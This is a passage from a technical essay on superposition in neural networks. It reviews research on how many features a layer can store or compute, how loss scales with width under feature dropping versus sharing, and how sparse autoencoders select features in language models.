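| Harder to learn | Small or none | More data, another optimizer, or more of the hard examples |

Shah and colleagues' test with the unreliable linear feature comes close to this comparison. In networks with one hidden layer, doubling the width from 100 to 200 neurons raised test accuracy from 94.0% to 94.9%, still below the 95% that the linear feature alone can reach, and the slab features remained unused. At 300 neurons the accuracy was 94.8%. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that width had little effect on the gap between easy and hard features, while extra depth tended to increase it.

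Making a network larger can even make the problem worse. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites a finding that larger models relied more on misleading features when those features carried more signal than the intended ones. Yunis found that combining several separately trained networks gave much better features for new data than one large network with more parameters. If width were the limit, the large network should have done at least as well.

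Width might still help with features that are hard to learn. A wider layer starts with more random neurons, so at least one is more likely to point roughly towards a given feature. Ren and colleagues found that this initial overlap shortens the time needed to learn the feature. The planted-feature experiments did not test widths close to those of current language models.

A more direct test would keep the width fixed and add an output that requires the missing feature. If the network learns the feature and represents the others as well as before, it had spare room. If another feature disappears or interference rises, the layer was full. The results of Hermann and Lampinen and of Lampinen and colleagues already suggest that small networks have spare room. When an easy feature and a hard one, a kind of exclusive-or, both predicted the same label, networks favored the easy one, but they learned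 a feature similar to the hard one perfectly when it had its own output.

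## What changes when the network must compute with its features?

The toy autoencoder only copies its inputs, but the networks in the previous section had to compute their harder features, such as an exclusive-or, because no single input contained them. A language model does both, passing some features along through its layers and combining others into new ones.

Computing with a feature takes a more accurate readout than storing it. Suppose a readout gives between 0 and 0.4 when a feature is absent and between 0.6 and 1 when it is present. A threshold of 0.5 always detects the feature, so the layer has stored it. Now suppose a neuron in the next layer must compute the AND of two such features, a new feature that is active only when both are. If the neuron adds the two readouts, it can get 1.4 when only one feature is present and 1.2 when both are, so no threshold on the sum works. For this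 neuron to be reliable, each readout has to be within 1/4 of the correct value of 0 or 1, whereas detection alone allows errors of almost 1/2. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves the stronger result that even when a linear rule can detect each of two features, there may be no ReLU layer that makes their AND detectable.

### How many ANDs the weights can specify

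Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, compare the width needed to store n′ output features with the width needed to compute them. Each output is the AND of two inputs, and at most two inputs are active at a time. Storing the outputs takes a width of order log n′, but computing them takes at least order

√(n′ log n′).

The second figure applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of n′ ANDs, with its weights determining which list. Different lists need different weights. The same n′ pairs can appear in n′! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(n′!) bits, or roughly n′ log₂ n′, to distinguish them. A layer of width m has about m² weights. If the number of layers and the bits per weight are both fixed, m² must therefore grow at least as fast as n′ log n′.

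Computing a million ANDs takes about 18.5 million bits of weights. With a single square weight matrix and 8 bits per weight, the width must be at least 1,520. The random directions of Garg and colleagues could store the same million outputs in about 220 dimensions if only one output is active at a time. For a trillion ANDs, the minimum width for computing them is 2.2 million, while storing the outputs would take about 440 dimensions.

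The bound still holds, with a smaller constant, if the network makes mistakes on a fixed fraction, less than half, of the relevant inputs. It is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. It doesn't limit the width needed for one particular list, since a network built for a single task doesn't need weights that could specify any other.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach the bound, computing any such list exactly with a width of order √n′ · log n′ and a constant number of layers. In the simplest case, each output has its own random set of neurons, which receives both of that output's inputs. A bias of −1 keeps those neurons inactive unless both inputs are active. Because the sets overlap, the outputs interfere with each other, and further steps average out and remove this interference. Allowing k active inputs instead of two multiplies the required network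 size by about k·2ᵏ·log n, so the construction is practical only for very sparse inputs.

These results lower the number of features a layer could hold if it has to compute them itself. The number of rare features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m, but the number of ANDs it can be set up to compute grows only as m²/log m. With 8-bit weights, a single matrix of width 10,000 has enough bits to specify any list of up to about 34 million ANDs.

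### Six ANDs from four neurons

Hänni and colleagues study one fixed task, computing the AND of every pair of n inputs. The obvious network uses one neuron per pair, or about n²/2 neurons. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons that read both inputs.

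For example, four inputs, A, B, C and D, form six pairs, and four neurons can compute all six ANDs if each reads a different set of three inputs. Suppose A and B are active, each with value 1.

| Neuron reads | Sum of inputs | Output after the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 |
| A, B, D | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, D | 1 | 0 |

Two neurons read both A and B, and their average is 1, which is correct. The readout for A and C is the average of the first and third neurons, which is 1/2. The readouts for the other three pairs with exactly one active input are also 1/2, and the readout for C and D is 0. A threshold of 3/4 therefore identifies the one true AND, and by symmetry it does so for any two active inputs. With a single active input, every neuron outputs 0.

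The scheme becomes more efficient as the number of inputs grows. With eleven inputs, eleven neurons with five inputs each can compute all 55 pairwise ANDs if any two neurons share exactly two inputs. But the scheme fails when too many inputs are active. If A, B and C are all active in the four-neuron network, the readout for A AND D is 1, although D is inactive.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active inputs, the width needs to grow only as a power of log n, divided by ε², to keep every readout within ε of the correct value. This result describes growth for very large n. The proof uses the eighth power, and Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 25 billion for a million inputs. That is fewer than the 500 billion pairs of inputs but far more than the million inputs. If the inputs overlap in a narrower layer, the width grows roughly as √n/ε².

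There are about n²/2 pairs, so √n is much smaller than the width Adler and Shavit require for that many outputs. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results don't conflict because the all-pairs network always computes the same outputs. Its weights therefore don't have to specify which list of outputs to compute.

Hänni and colleagues also show that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable, so a successful probe for an AND is not evidence that training selected it or that later layers use it. The readouts also contain small errors, which would grow if one such layer fed another. To limit this growth in deep networks, Hänni and colleagues insert layers that round each feature back towards 0 or 1. According to their proof sketch, this lets a network emulate a circuit with n features per step, at most k of them active at a time, using a width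 of roughly n^(2/3)·k².

Training may find different networks from these designed ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports on small ReLU networks trained on the all-pairs task. When the inputs were sparse enough, the trained networks spread each AND over as many neurons as possible, whereas the designed networks have mostly zero weights.

### A hidden term in the task

The best-studied trained example has a simpler task. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons unchanged, was supposed to supply x, leaving 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions.

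A simple solution gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower squared error than this, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than true computation in superposition would, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

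Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the lower loss to the residual connection. Inputs entered the network along 100 fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Such directions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the connection returned each input mixed with small amounts of the others. The neurons could reduce the loss by correcting this mixture. Their actual target was

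y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the corrections.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a network directly on this target with different choices of M. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so ignoring half the features gives 1/12, or 0.0833, per feature. With M set to zero, the network did no better than this on sparse inputs. With random entries in M, the loss fell as the entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose again. When training continued without the mixing term, the loss went straight back to that of the simple solution, so the term did more than help training find a good solution to the clean task.

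Adding the mixing term M to the target probably lowers the loss because M makes some combinations of inputs matter more than others. A network with 50 neurons can then handle the 50 most important combinations and incur less loss on the rest, much as a linear network keeps the principal components of its data. The trained weights fit this explanation, since the neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions to which M gave the most weight. But weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M did not achieve a loss as low as the trained network's, so the explanation is incomplete. Shi and colleagues also note that the loss curves come from single runs. The comparison with M set to zero is still strong evidence against the original interpretation, because true computation in superposition should not have needed the mixing term.

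### The exponent of the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and varied the loss. Each of the 100 features was active on 2% of inputs. With squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

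They measured how evenly the error was spread by dividing its standard deviation across features by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 under squared error. For exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 across ten random seeds.

The difference comes from how heavily each loss penalizes a few large errors compared with many small ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, 1. The sum of fourth powers is 1 for the single large error but only 0.01 for the hundred small ones.

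The same arithmetic applies to this network when one feature is active with value 1. Suppose the network treats all 100 features alike and outputs c for the active one. The Welch bound implies that, with twice as many features as neurons, the squared interference on the other 99 outputs adds up to at least c². The total squared error is then at least (1 − c)² + c², which is never less than 1/2. If the network instead drops half of the features, its error is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, so the average is also 1/2. Under squared error, sharing neurons is therefore at best as good as dropping half of the features on such inputs.

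The table compares the two solutions under both losses. For the networks that share, the interference is assumed to be as small as the bound allows and equal on all 99 outputs.

| Network | Error on the active feature | Error on each other output | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves 50 features, drops 50 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shares, with c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
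| Shares, with c = 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.006 |

Setting c = 0.82 minimizes the fourth-power loss. This gives 42% more squared error than dropping half of the features, but reduces the fourth-power loss almost ninetyfold. Similarly, the trained network returned active features at about 0.81 of their correct size, and its fourth-power loss was about 1/28 of the loss from dropping half of the features. The real advantage is probably smaller because the interference is uneven and several features can be active at once. In the idealized case, sharing beats dropping for every exponent above 2, which agrees with the results for the exponents that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried.

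### The code that training found

Under the fourth-power loss, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. A feature's weights averaged 0.34 to the neurons it used and −0.02 to the others. The output weights were close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the set of neurons identifies a feature by moving the activations produced by one feature to another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the largest output. They also rebuilt the network from the sets of neurons and three numbers: one weight for the neurons in a feature's set, another for those outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network. A designed code with five neurons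 per feature and small overlaps did equally well, so the exact choice of neurons seems to matter little.

This clearly resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, although their network computes ANDs of 0/1 inputs and this one applies ReLU to graded values. This evidence for sharing is much stronger than the original comparison of losses because it shows which neurons compute each feature and the effect of changing them.

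Borobia and colleagues also compared the two losses in networks with twice as many features as neurons. The table shows the limits they calculated on the number of active features. In the worst case, a linear rule can detect every feature only while the number active is below the limit.

| Width | Squared error | Fourth-power loss | Untrained random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
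| 100 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

Under squared error, some feature directions were so short that other features could hide them even when only two were active. Random directions of similar length avoid this problem without any training and come fairly close to the fourth-power networks. The difference between the two losses therefore comes mostly from whether the network neglects some features, and less from how well it arranges the ones it keeps.

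### Other outputs and deeper networks

In these experiments, the network handled either 50 features or all 100, depending only on the exponent in the loss. The features' importance and frequency and the network's width and architecture stayed the same, so the shape of the loss has an effect separate from that of importance.

But networks trained with squared error don't always drop features. The toy autoencoder shares dimensions among features under squared error because a ReLU after the readout removes negative interference. The compressed-computation network has no ReLU after its output weights, so all of its interference counts as error. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhage and colleagues in which a network with an output ReLU learned to compute the absolute values of sparse features. It shared neurons among features, and some neurons pushed unwanted outputs below zero,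 where the ReLU removed them. Training a network with an output ReLU on the clean task, using squared error, would show whether the exponent matters as much when the network can remove interference this way.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found similarly even errors in a larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, but did not check whether it used the same kind of code. They also leave open whether sharing still arises in networks with several layers, and whether such networks learn the rounding steps that Hänni and colleagues proposed.

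It isn't clear which exponent would apply to a hidden layer in a deep network. The training loss measures errors in the final output, so how much an error in a hidden feature raises the loss depends on what later layers do with it. If they filter out small errors and pass on large ones, many small errors will raise the loss less than a few large ones, as they do under a higher exponent. Hänni and colleagues cite a study of a small GPT-2 model in which slight changes to the activations barely altered the output, which they consider weak evidence of error correction. Language models also train on the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next word, a loss that none of the compressed-computation experiments used.

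## Does loss fall with width as dropping or as sharing predicts?

A network that drops rare features and one that stores every feature with interference should both have lower loss as they get wider, but the loss should fall at different rates. Nobody can list the features that a trained language model drops, so the measured rate serves as indirect evidence about whether dropped features or interference limits real networks.

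### The two predicted curves

Suppose the i-th most frequent feature is active with probability proportional to i^(−α). The larger α is, the faster frequency falls with rank. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern with α close to 1, which linguists call Zipf's law.

Suppose that a layer gives the m most frequent features a dimension each and drops the rest. All of its loss then comes from the dropped features, and each adds an error proportional to its firing probability. If α is above 1 and n is much larger than m, the loss is proportional to

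(m + 1)^(−α) + (m + 2)^(−α) + … + n^(−α) ≈ m^(−(α−1)) / (α − 1).

The loss therefore falls as a power of the width, with exponent α − 1.

If the layer instead represents all n features with overlapping directions, the loss comes from interference. The mean squared overlap between directions is about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m. The frequencies affect the size of the loss but, to a first approximation, not the exponent, which is 1.

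At α = 1.5, doubling the width divides the loss by about 1.41 if the layer drops features and by 2 if it shares dimensions. At α = 2, the loss halves in both cases, so the loss curve doesn't show which one the layer is doing. At α = 1, the sum over the dropped features is about ln(n/m), so if the layer drops features, its loss falls only logarithmically with width. With 10 million features, widening such a layer from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would lower its loss by 7.5%.

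A layer can also drop some features and have the rest share dimensions, as the toy autoencoder does below its critical width. If it represents 30 features per dimension, most frequent first, the loss from the dropped features is proportional to (30m)^(−(α−1)). This loss is smaller than with one feature per dimension but has the same exponent, so an exponent of α − 1 is not evidence against superposition. If the number of represented features grows as m², the exponent doubles to 2(α − 1), which equals the exponent for sharing when α = 1.5.

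| Features the layer represents | Exponent | Doubling the width at α = 1.5 divides the loss by |
|---|---|---|
| The m most frequent | α − 1 | 1.41 |
| The 30m most frequent, ignoring interference | α − 1 | 1.41 |
| The m² most frequent, ignoring interference | 2(α − 1) | 2 |
| All, with overlapping directions | 1 | 2 |

### Toy autoencoders that drop or share

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore tested both predictions on toy autoencoders with known features. They used weight decay to control how many features each network represented. At a suitable strength, weight decay leaves a network representing about m features. To make networks represent all n, they used negative weight decay, which pulls every direction towards length 1.

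With positive weight decay, the loss closely matched 4/3 (the mean square of an active feature's value) times the total frequency of the dropped features. It was slightly higher because the networks did not keep exactly the most frequent features. In the nine settings closest to the ideal of m perfectly stored features, the fitted exponents were close to α − 1.

With negative weight decay, the exponent hardly depended on the feature frequencies. Liu, Liu and Gore trained networks with widths from 8 to 1,024 on data with 10,240 features and an average of one active feature per input. The fitted exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequency fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when it fell as i^(−1.2), and 0.89 ± 0.05 when it fell linearly. The linear case separates the predictions most clearly. Between widths of 32 and 1,024, the loss would fall by less than a fifth if the layer kept only m features,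 but it falls about 22-fold with an exponent of 0.89.

At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower losses. This agrees with the earlier calculations, where sharing gives a lower loss than dropping for rare features. However, weight decay determined which code each network used, so these runs compare the effects of the two codes but don't show which one training would produce otherwise. Guo and colleagues did not force the directions to length 1, and their loss fell as 1/m only above the critical width.

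The sharing exponent also rose above 1 when frequencies were very unequal. In smaller networks with 1,000 features, the frequent features had directions longer than 1 and mean squared overlaps close to the Welch bound, while the rarer ones had shorter directions and larger overlaps. The frequent group had about m²/2 members, which is close to the largest number of directions in m dimensions that can all overlap equally. If widening the layer doesn't reduce the error on the remaining features, their contribution to the loss falls as

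(m²/2)^(−(α−1)), or m^(−2(α−1)) up to a constant.

The fitted exponents were close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the feature frequencies began to affect the exponent at about α = 1.5. Under this rule, α = 2 would distinguish the codes after all, because the exponent would be 2 for sharing and 1 for dropping.

Liu, Liu and Gore observed the rule but can't derive it, and it is unlikely to hold at every width. If a loss is the sum of two falling terms with fixed coefficients, the slower-falling term eventually dominates, which would give the smaller exponent. They suggest that training shifts the balance between the two groups so that the loss follows the faster decline. Their main fits covered only widths from 10 to 100. In extra runs with widths from 50 to 150, where all 1,000 features could belong to the frequent group, the exponent for α above 1.5 rose only a little and stayed below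 2(α − 1).

The mean number of active features, Ē, affected the size of the loss but not the exponent. At α = 1, the loss was roughly proportional to Ē for Ē from 1 to about 7.5.

### The language-model test

Liu, Liu and Gore applied the sharing prediction to language models by treating each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix called the language-model head to produce a score for each possible next token. The matrix has one row per token, and these rows serve as the feature directions. There are more than 50,000 rows in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions.

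"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" analysed the output heads of four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each row of a head corresponds to one token, and no row had a length near zero, so the heads represented every token. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. In four text collections, token frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent close to 1. At that exponent, loss would fall logarithmically with width if the models dropped tokens, and as 1/m if tokens shared dimensions.

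Liu, Liu and Gore connected the toy autoencoder's squared error to a language model's logarithmic loss by considering final activations that point exactly along the correct token's row. When the overlaps are small, the part of the logarithmic loss that depends on width is approximately proportional to the sum of their squares. The approximation also requires that row lengths not depend on width, which was roughly true in the models they measured.

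They then evaluated every model on the four text collections and fitted the losses with

L = C/m^a + a constant.

The fit used the same C and exponent a for all the models, but a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. Each constant represents the part of the loss that more width can't reduce, such as the part due to the unpredictability of the text. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width divides the reducible part of the loss by about 1.9. The exponent for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, a separate family, was 0.88 ± 0.06. It came from combining two published relationships, one between loss and parameter count and the other between parameter count and width.

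These results make it very unlikely that the heads drop tokens. But a model has to be able to output any token, so it has a reason to keep a row for each one. A feature such as "the text is in French" has no row in the head, and a model could drop many such features while representing every token. Shi and colleagues object that the analysis treats tokens as the basic features and doesn't measure the intermediate layers. In their view, it supports a claim about the head but doesn't identify the mechanism behind the whole network's loss.

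The 1/m overlaps are also weak evidence about what training did, since random directions have almost the same mean squared overlap as the best possible arrangement. An exponent near 1 can have other causes too. Liu, Liu and Gore cite a model in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, so that averaging alone makes the loss fall as 1/m. They think this model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. Dropping would also give an exponent of 0.9 if the relevant features were concepts rather than tokens and their frequencies fell as i^(−1.9), but nobody has measured those frequencies.

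Depth complicates the fit too, because wider models usually have more layers. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the two effects by writing the loss as

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀,

where τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. They attribute the depth term to layers that each make a similar correction, so that their errors average out. If depth grows in proportion to width, the second and third terms have the same shape. This happens exactly in Farseer, one of the families they studied, and they acknowledge that its data can't separate the two coefficients. An exponent near 1 for width could therefore come partly from depth.

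Liu and Gore found that the formula fits Pythia and Chinchilla well with the exponents fixed in advance, and they report that letting the exponents vary also works. They consider the Pythia evidence less conclusive for width and depth than for training time, because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes. They call their proposal a hypothesis that needs further verification. If it is right, feature frequencies mainly change the coefficient c₂ and leave the exponent at 1.

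Shi and colleagues suggest a more informative test: checking whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. For example, one could train models of equal depth on texts with different frequency distributions. The exponent should stay near 1 if sharing limits the models, and follow α if dropping does.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

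Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, attribute the same smooth decline in loss to dropping. They propose that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and larger networks acquire more of them, from the most frequently useful to the least.

If each prediction relies on at most one quantum, and learning any quantum reduces the loss on its predictions by the same amount, the remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the missing quanta. After the network has learned the k most frequent, this falls as k^(−(α−1)), the same sum as for dropped features. Michaud and colleagues then assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so that k is proportional to the parameter count N and the loss falls as N^(−(α−1)). (Their own α is one less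 than the α used here.)

The model makes a similar prediction for data. Suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, as toy autoencoders seemed to need about ten occurrences of a feature. Then D training examples are enough to learn about D^(1/α) quanta, and the loss falls as D^(−(α−1)/α), more slowly than it does with parameters.

To check that a network can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether the number of ones among three specific input bits is odd or even, and part of the input indicates which subtask to do. The frequency of the i-th most common subtask was proportional to i^(−1.4). They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On any one subtask, the loss stayed high below a certain width and dropped sharply above it, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly,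 in line with the predicted exponent of 0.4. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, though less regularly as width increased than as data increased, possibly because initialization affected which subtasks a network learned.

This is good evidence that dropping can produce a smooth loss curve. It doesn't contradict the result for toy autoencoders, because these networks had to compute something different for each task. A hidden layer can store far more rare features than its weights can specify computations for. So a language model might share dimensions among its stored features and still have too few parameters to learn every skill.

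The evidence for separate skills is mixed in Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI trained at many sizes. Michaud and colleagues analysed seven of these models and found that mean loss fell as N^(−0.083) across the six smallest. They excluded the largest because it did not fit the curve. If each token depended on a single quantum, its loss should drop suddenly at one model size. Some tokens behaved this way, but most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting those tokens depends on many quanta at once.

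That explanation makes the model hard to refute, because enough small, sudden improvements look the same as a gradual one. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler account. They also trained only one model of each size, so some apparent jumps could be noise. Sharing predicts gradual improvement without this extra assumption, since widening a layer reduces interference on all its features at once.

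A loss exponent of 0.083 implies that the frequencies of the quanta fall as i^(−1.083). To look for this distribution, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which the loss had similar gradients. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with 1.083. But exponents from 1.04 to 1.44 would give loss exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, an elevenfold range, so this is a lenient test. The groups also contain only skills that the model already has, so they provide no direct evidence about the ones it lacks.

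The exponents 0.083 and 0.91 seem hard to reconcile, especially since both analyses include Pythia. Part of the difference is that 0.083 describes how loss falls with parameter count, while 0.91 describes how it falls with width. In the four families that Liu, Liu and Gore studied, the parameter count grows roughly as m^2.5, so N^(−0.083) is about m^(−0.2). Much of the remaining difference may come from the constants in the fit. For example, a loss of 2 + 1,000/m falls from 3 to 2.5 when the width doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. Fitting the whole loss as a single power gives an exponent of about 0.26, but after subtracting the 2 the exponent is exactly 1. Whether the exponent supports dropping or sharing therefore depends heavily on how much of the loss is unavoidable, which nobody can measure directly.

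Later work has kept the idea of quanta but changed the explanation of how networks acquire them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. When α = 1, the model predicts an exponent of zero for parameters, which clearly disagrees with observations. The paper offers other models of how skills interact, one of which gives more realistic exponents when α = 1.

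*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the model to training on repeated text. Repeating text adds no examples of new rare skills, so parameters and unique data both limit how many quanta a network learns. On this account, widening a network helps less when the text contains too few examples of the skills it still lacks. If loss levelled off as width grew, the cause would then be a shortage of data, even though the layer has room for more features.

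### Distilling Pythia into narrower models

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, used it to test whether narrow models lose features. They argue that a student's loss cannot fall below some minimum because its layers are too narrow for all the teacher's features. They estimate that a layer can hold m / (p ln(1/p)) features, the expression Guo and colleagues derived for a toy autoencoder below its critical width. The formula allows sharing, but assumes that the student keeps the most important features without error and drops the rest. The predicted minimum loss is the total importance of the dropped features.

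Sarkar and Deka tested the formula on toy autoencoders with 10 to 40 features and at most ten dimensions, where the predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.93. They then applied it to Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers of width 1,024. A sparse autoencoder on layer 12 found 28,665 features, of which about 218 were active at a time. For these numbers, the formula gives a capacity of about 27 features per dimension, so a layer would need a width of about 1,065 to hold all 28,665.

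The five trained students have the teacher's depth and vocabulary but different widths. The measured loss is the KL divergence per token, which is zero when the student gives every next token the same probability as the teacher.

| Student width | Features kept (predicted) | Features dropped (predicted) | Importance dropped (predicted) | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 25,219 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
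| 256 | 6,892 | 21,773 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 14,881 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 7,989 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 1,097 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The predicted and measured values are in different units, so Sarkar and Deka multiplied the prediction by a constant, 8.97, and added a baseline of 0.623 that doesn't depend on width. The result fits the measured losses with an R² of 0.993, but without the baseline the prediction fits them badly.

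The baseline is a serious problem for their explanation, because neither width nor architecture can account for the loss of 0.586 at width 1,024. That student has as many layers and dimensions as the teacher, so it could in principle have the teacher's weights and a loss of zero. The loss more likely comes from incomplete training, which may also have affected the narrower students. Sarkar and Deka trained the students for 30,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens, whereas the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion. At width 128, another 10,000 steps lowered the loss by 2.8%.

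Five points are also too few to establish the curve's shape. Sarkar and Deka fitted a power law to the same losses and obtained an exponent of 0.47 and a baseline of only 0.13. On this curve, limited width accounts for about 0.45 of the loss at width 1,024, compared with about 0.001 in the calculation from dropped features. The measured losses also fit a straight line in 1/m well, as sharing predicts.

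| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Baseline | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of dropped features | 2 | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| 1/m | 2 | 0.52 | 0.979 |
| Power of m with fitted exponent | 3 | 0.13 | 0.998 |

The losses therefore show that narrower students do worse, but not that they do worse because they drop features.

The predicted numbers of dropped features are uncertain as well. Sarkar and Deka define a feature's importance as its mean squared activation in the sparse autoencoder, but a strongly active feature may have little effect on the next token. They assume, citing the allocation theory of Scherlis and colleagues, that students keep features in order of importance, but they don't check this in the trained students. The feature count also depends on the sparse autoencoder, which could represent at most 32,768 features.

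For layer 8, the paper gives two conflicting counts of active features. Its table of measurements lists an average of 234.9, while the text and training curves give about 7,400. With 234.9, the width needed to hold all 31,006 features found in that layer is 1,147, close to the figures for the other two layers measured. With 7,400, the same formula gives about 10,600, ten times the teacher's width. This conflict undermines the claim that all three layers agree, but it doesn't change the predicted losses in the table above, which come from layer 12.

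Sarkar and Deka also trained linear probes to detect six properties of a text from layer 12 of the teacher and three students. The probes did almost as well on the narrowest student as on the teacher. Guessing would have scored 50%.

| Property | Teacher | Student of width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a question | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Is in French | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Contains code | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Is about sports | 96.5% | 94.1% |
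| Is a legal text | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Is a medical text | 97.6% | 97.1% |

Sarkar and Deka conclude that broad properties survive because hundreds of finer features support each one, and that the loss comes from thousands of fine features that disappear. The probe results are consistent with this, but the probes would also succeed if the narrow student kept the fine features with more interference. Many of these properties are easy to recognise from individual words, and they report no scores for untrained students or for word counts alone. They also did not test any feature that their formula predicts a student should drop. They propose tracking individual features across student widths in future work. If students drop features, each feature should disappear below a particular width, starting with the least important, whereas sharing would make many features gradually harder to read as the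 students get narrower.

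## Which features are missing from trained language models?

Researchers can't tell from a loss curve which features a model has dropped. They first need a list of the features it keeps, which they make mainly with sparse autoencoders. But a sparse autoencoder also leaves features out, so a feature missing from its list may still be present in the network.

### How a sparse autoencoder selects features

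A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Their autoencoder first computes a value for each of F slots,

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ),

where the vector eᵢ and the constant bᵢ are learned. It then adds up the slots' directions dᵢ, weighted by these values, and a constant vector c:

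ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F.

If the directions have length 1, training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F).

The squared distance rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty λ keeps most slots at zero on any one token.

F can be thousands of times the layer's width, but it may still be smaller than the number of features in the layer. The autoencoder then faces the same selection problem as the network. Suppose the layer encodes a feature along a direction at right angles to all the others, and the feature has the value v whenever it is active, which happens with probability p. Without a slot, the feature adds v² to the loss each time it is active. With a slot, the best value for the slot is v − λ/2, and the average saving is

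p(v − λ/2)²,

provided that v is above λ/2. The saving is proportional to p, so slots go to frequent features first. A feature that is 100 times rarer than another needs a v − λ/2 ten times as large to be worth as much. A feature with v below λ/2 never gets a slot. A dictionary can therefore omit a rare or weakly active feature that the network represents perfectly well.

### Concepts missing from the dictionaries

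Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many slots were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Slots | Dead slots | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

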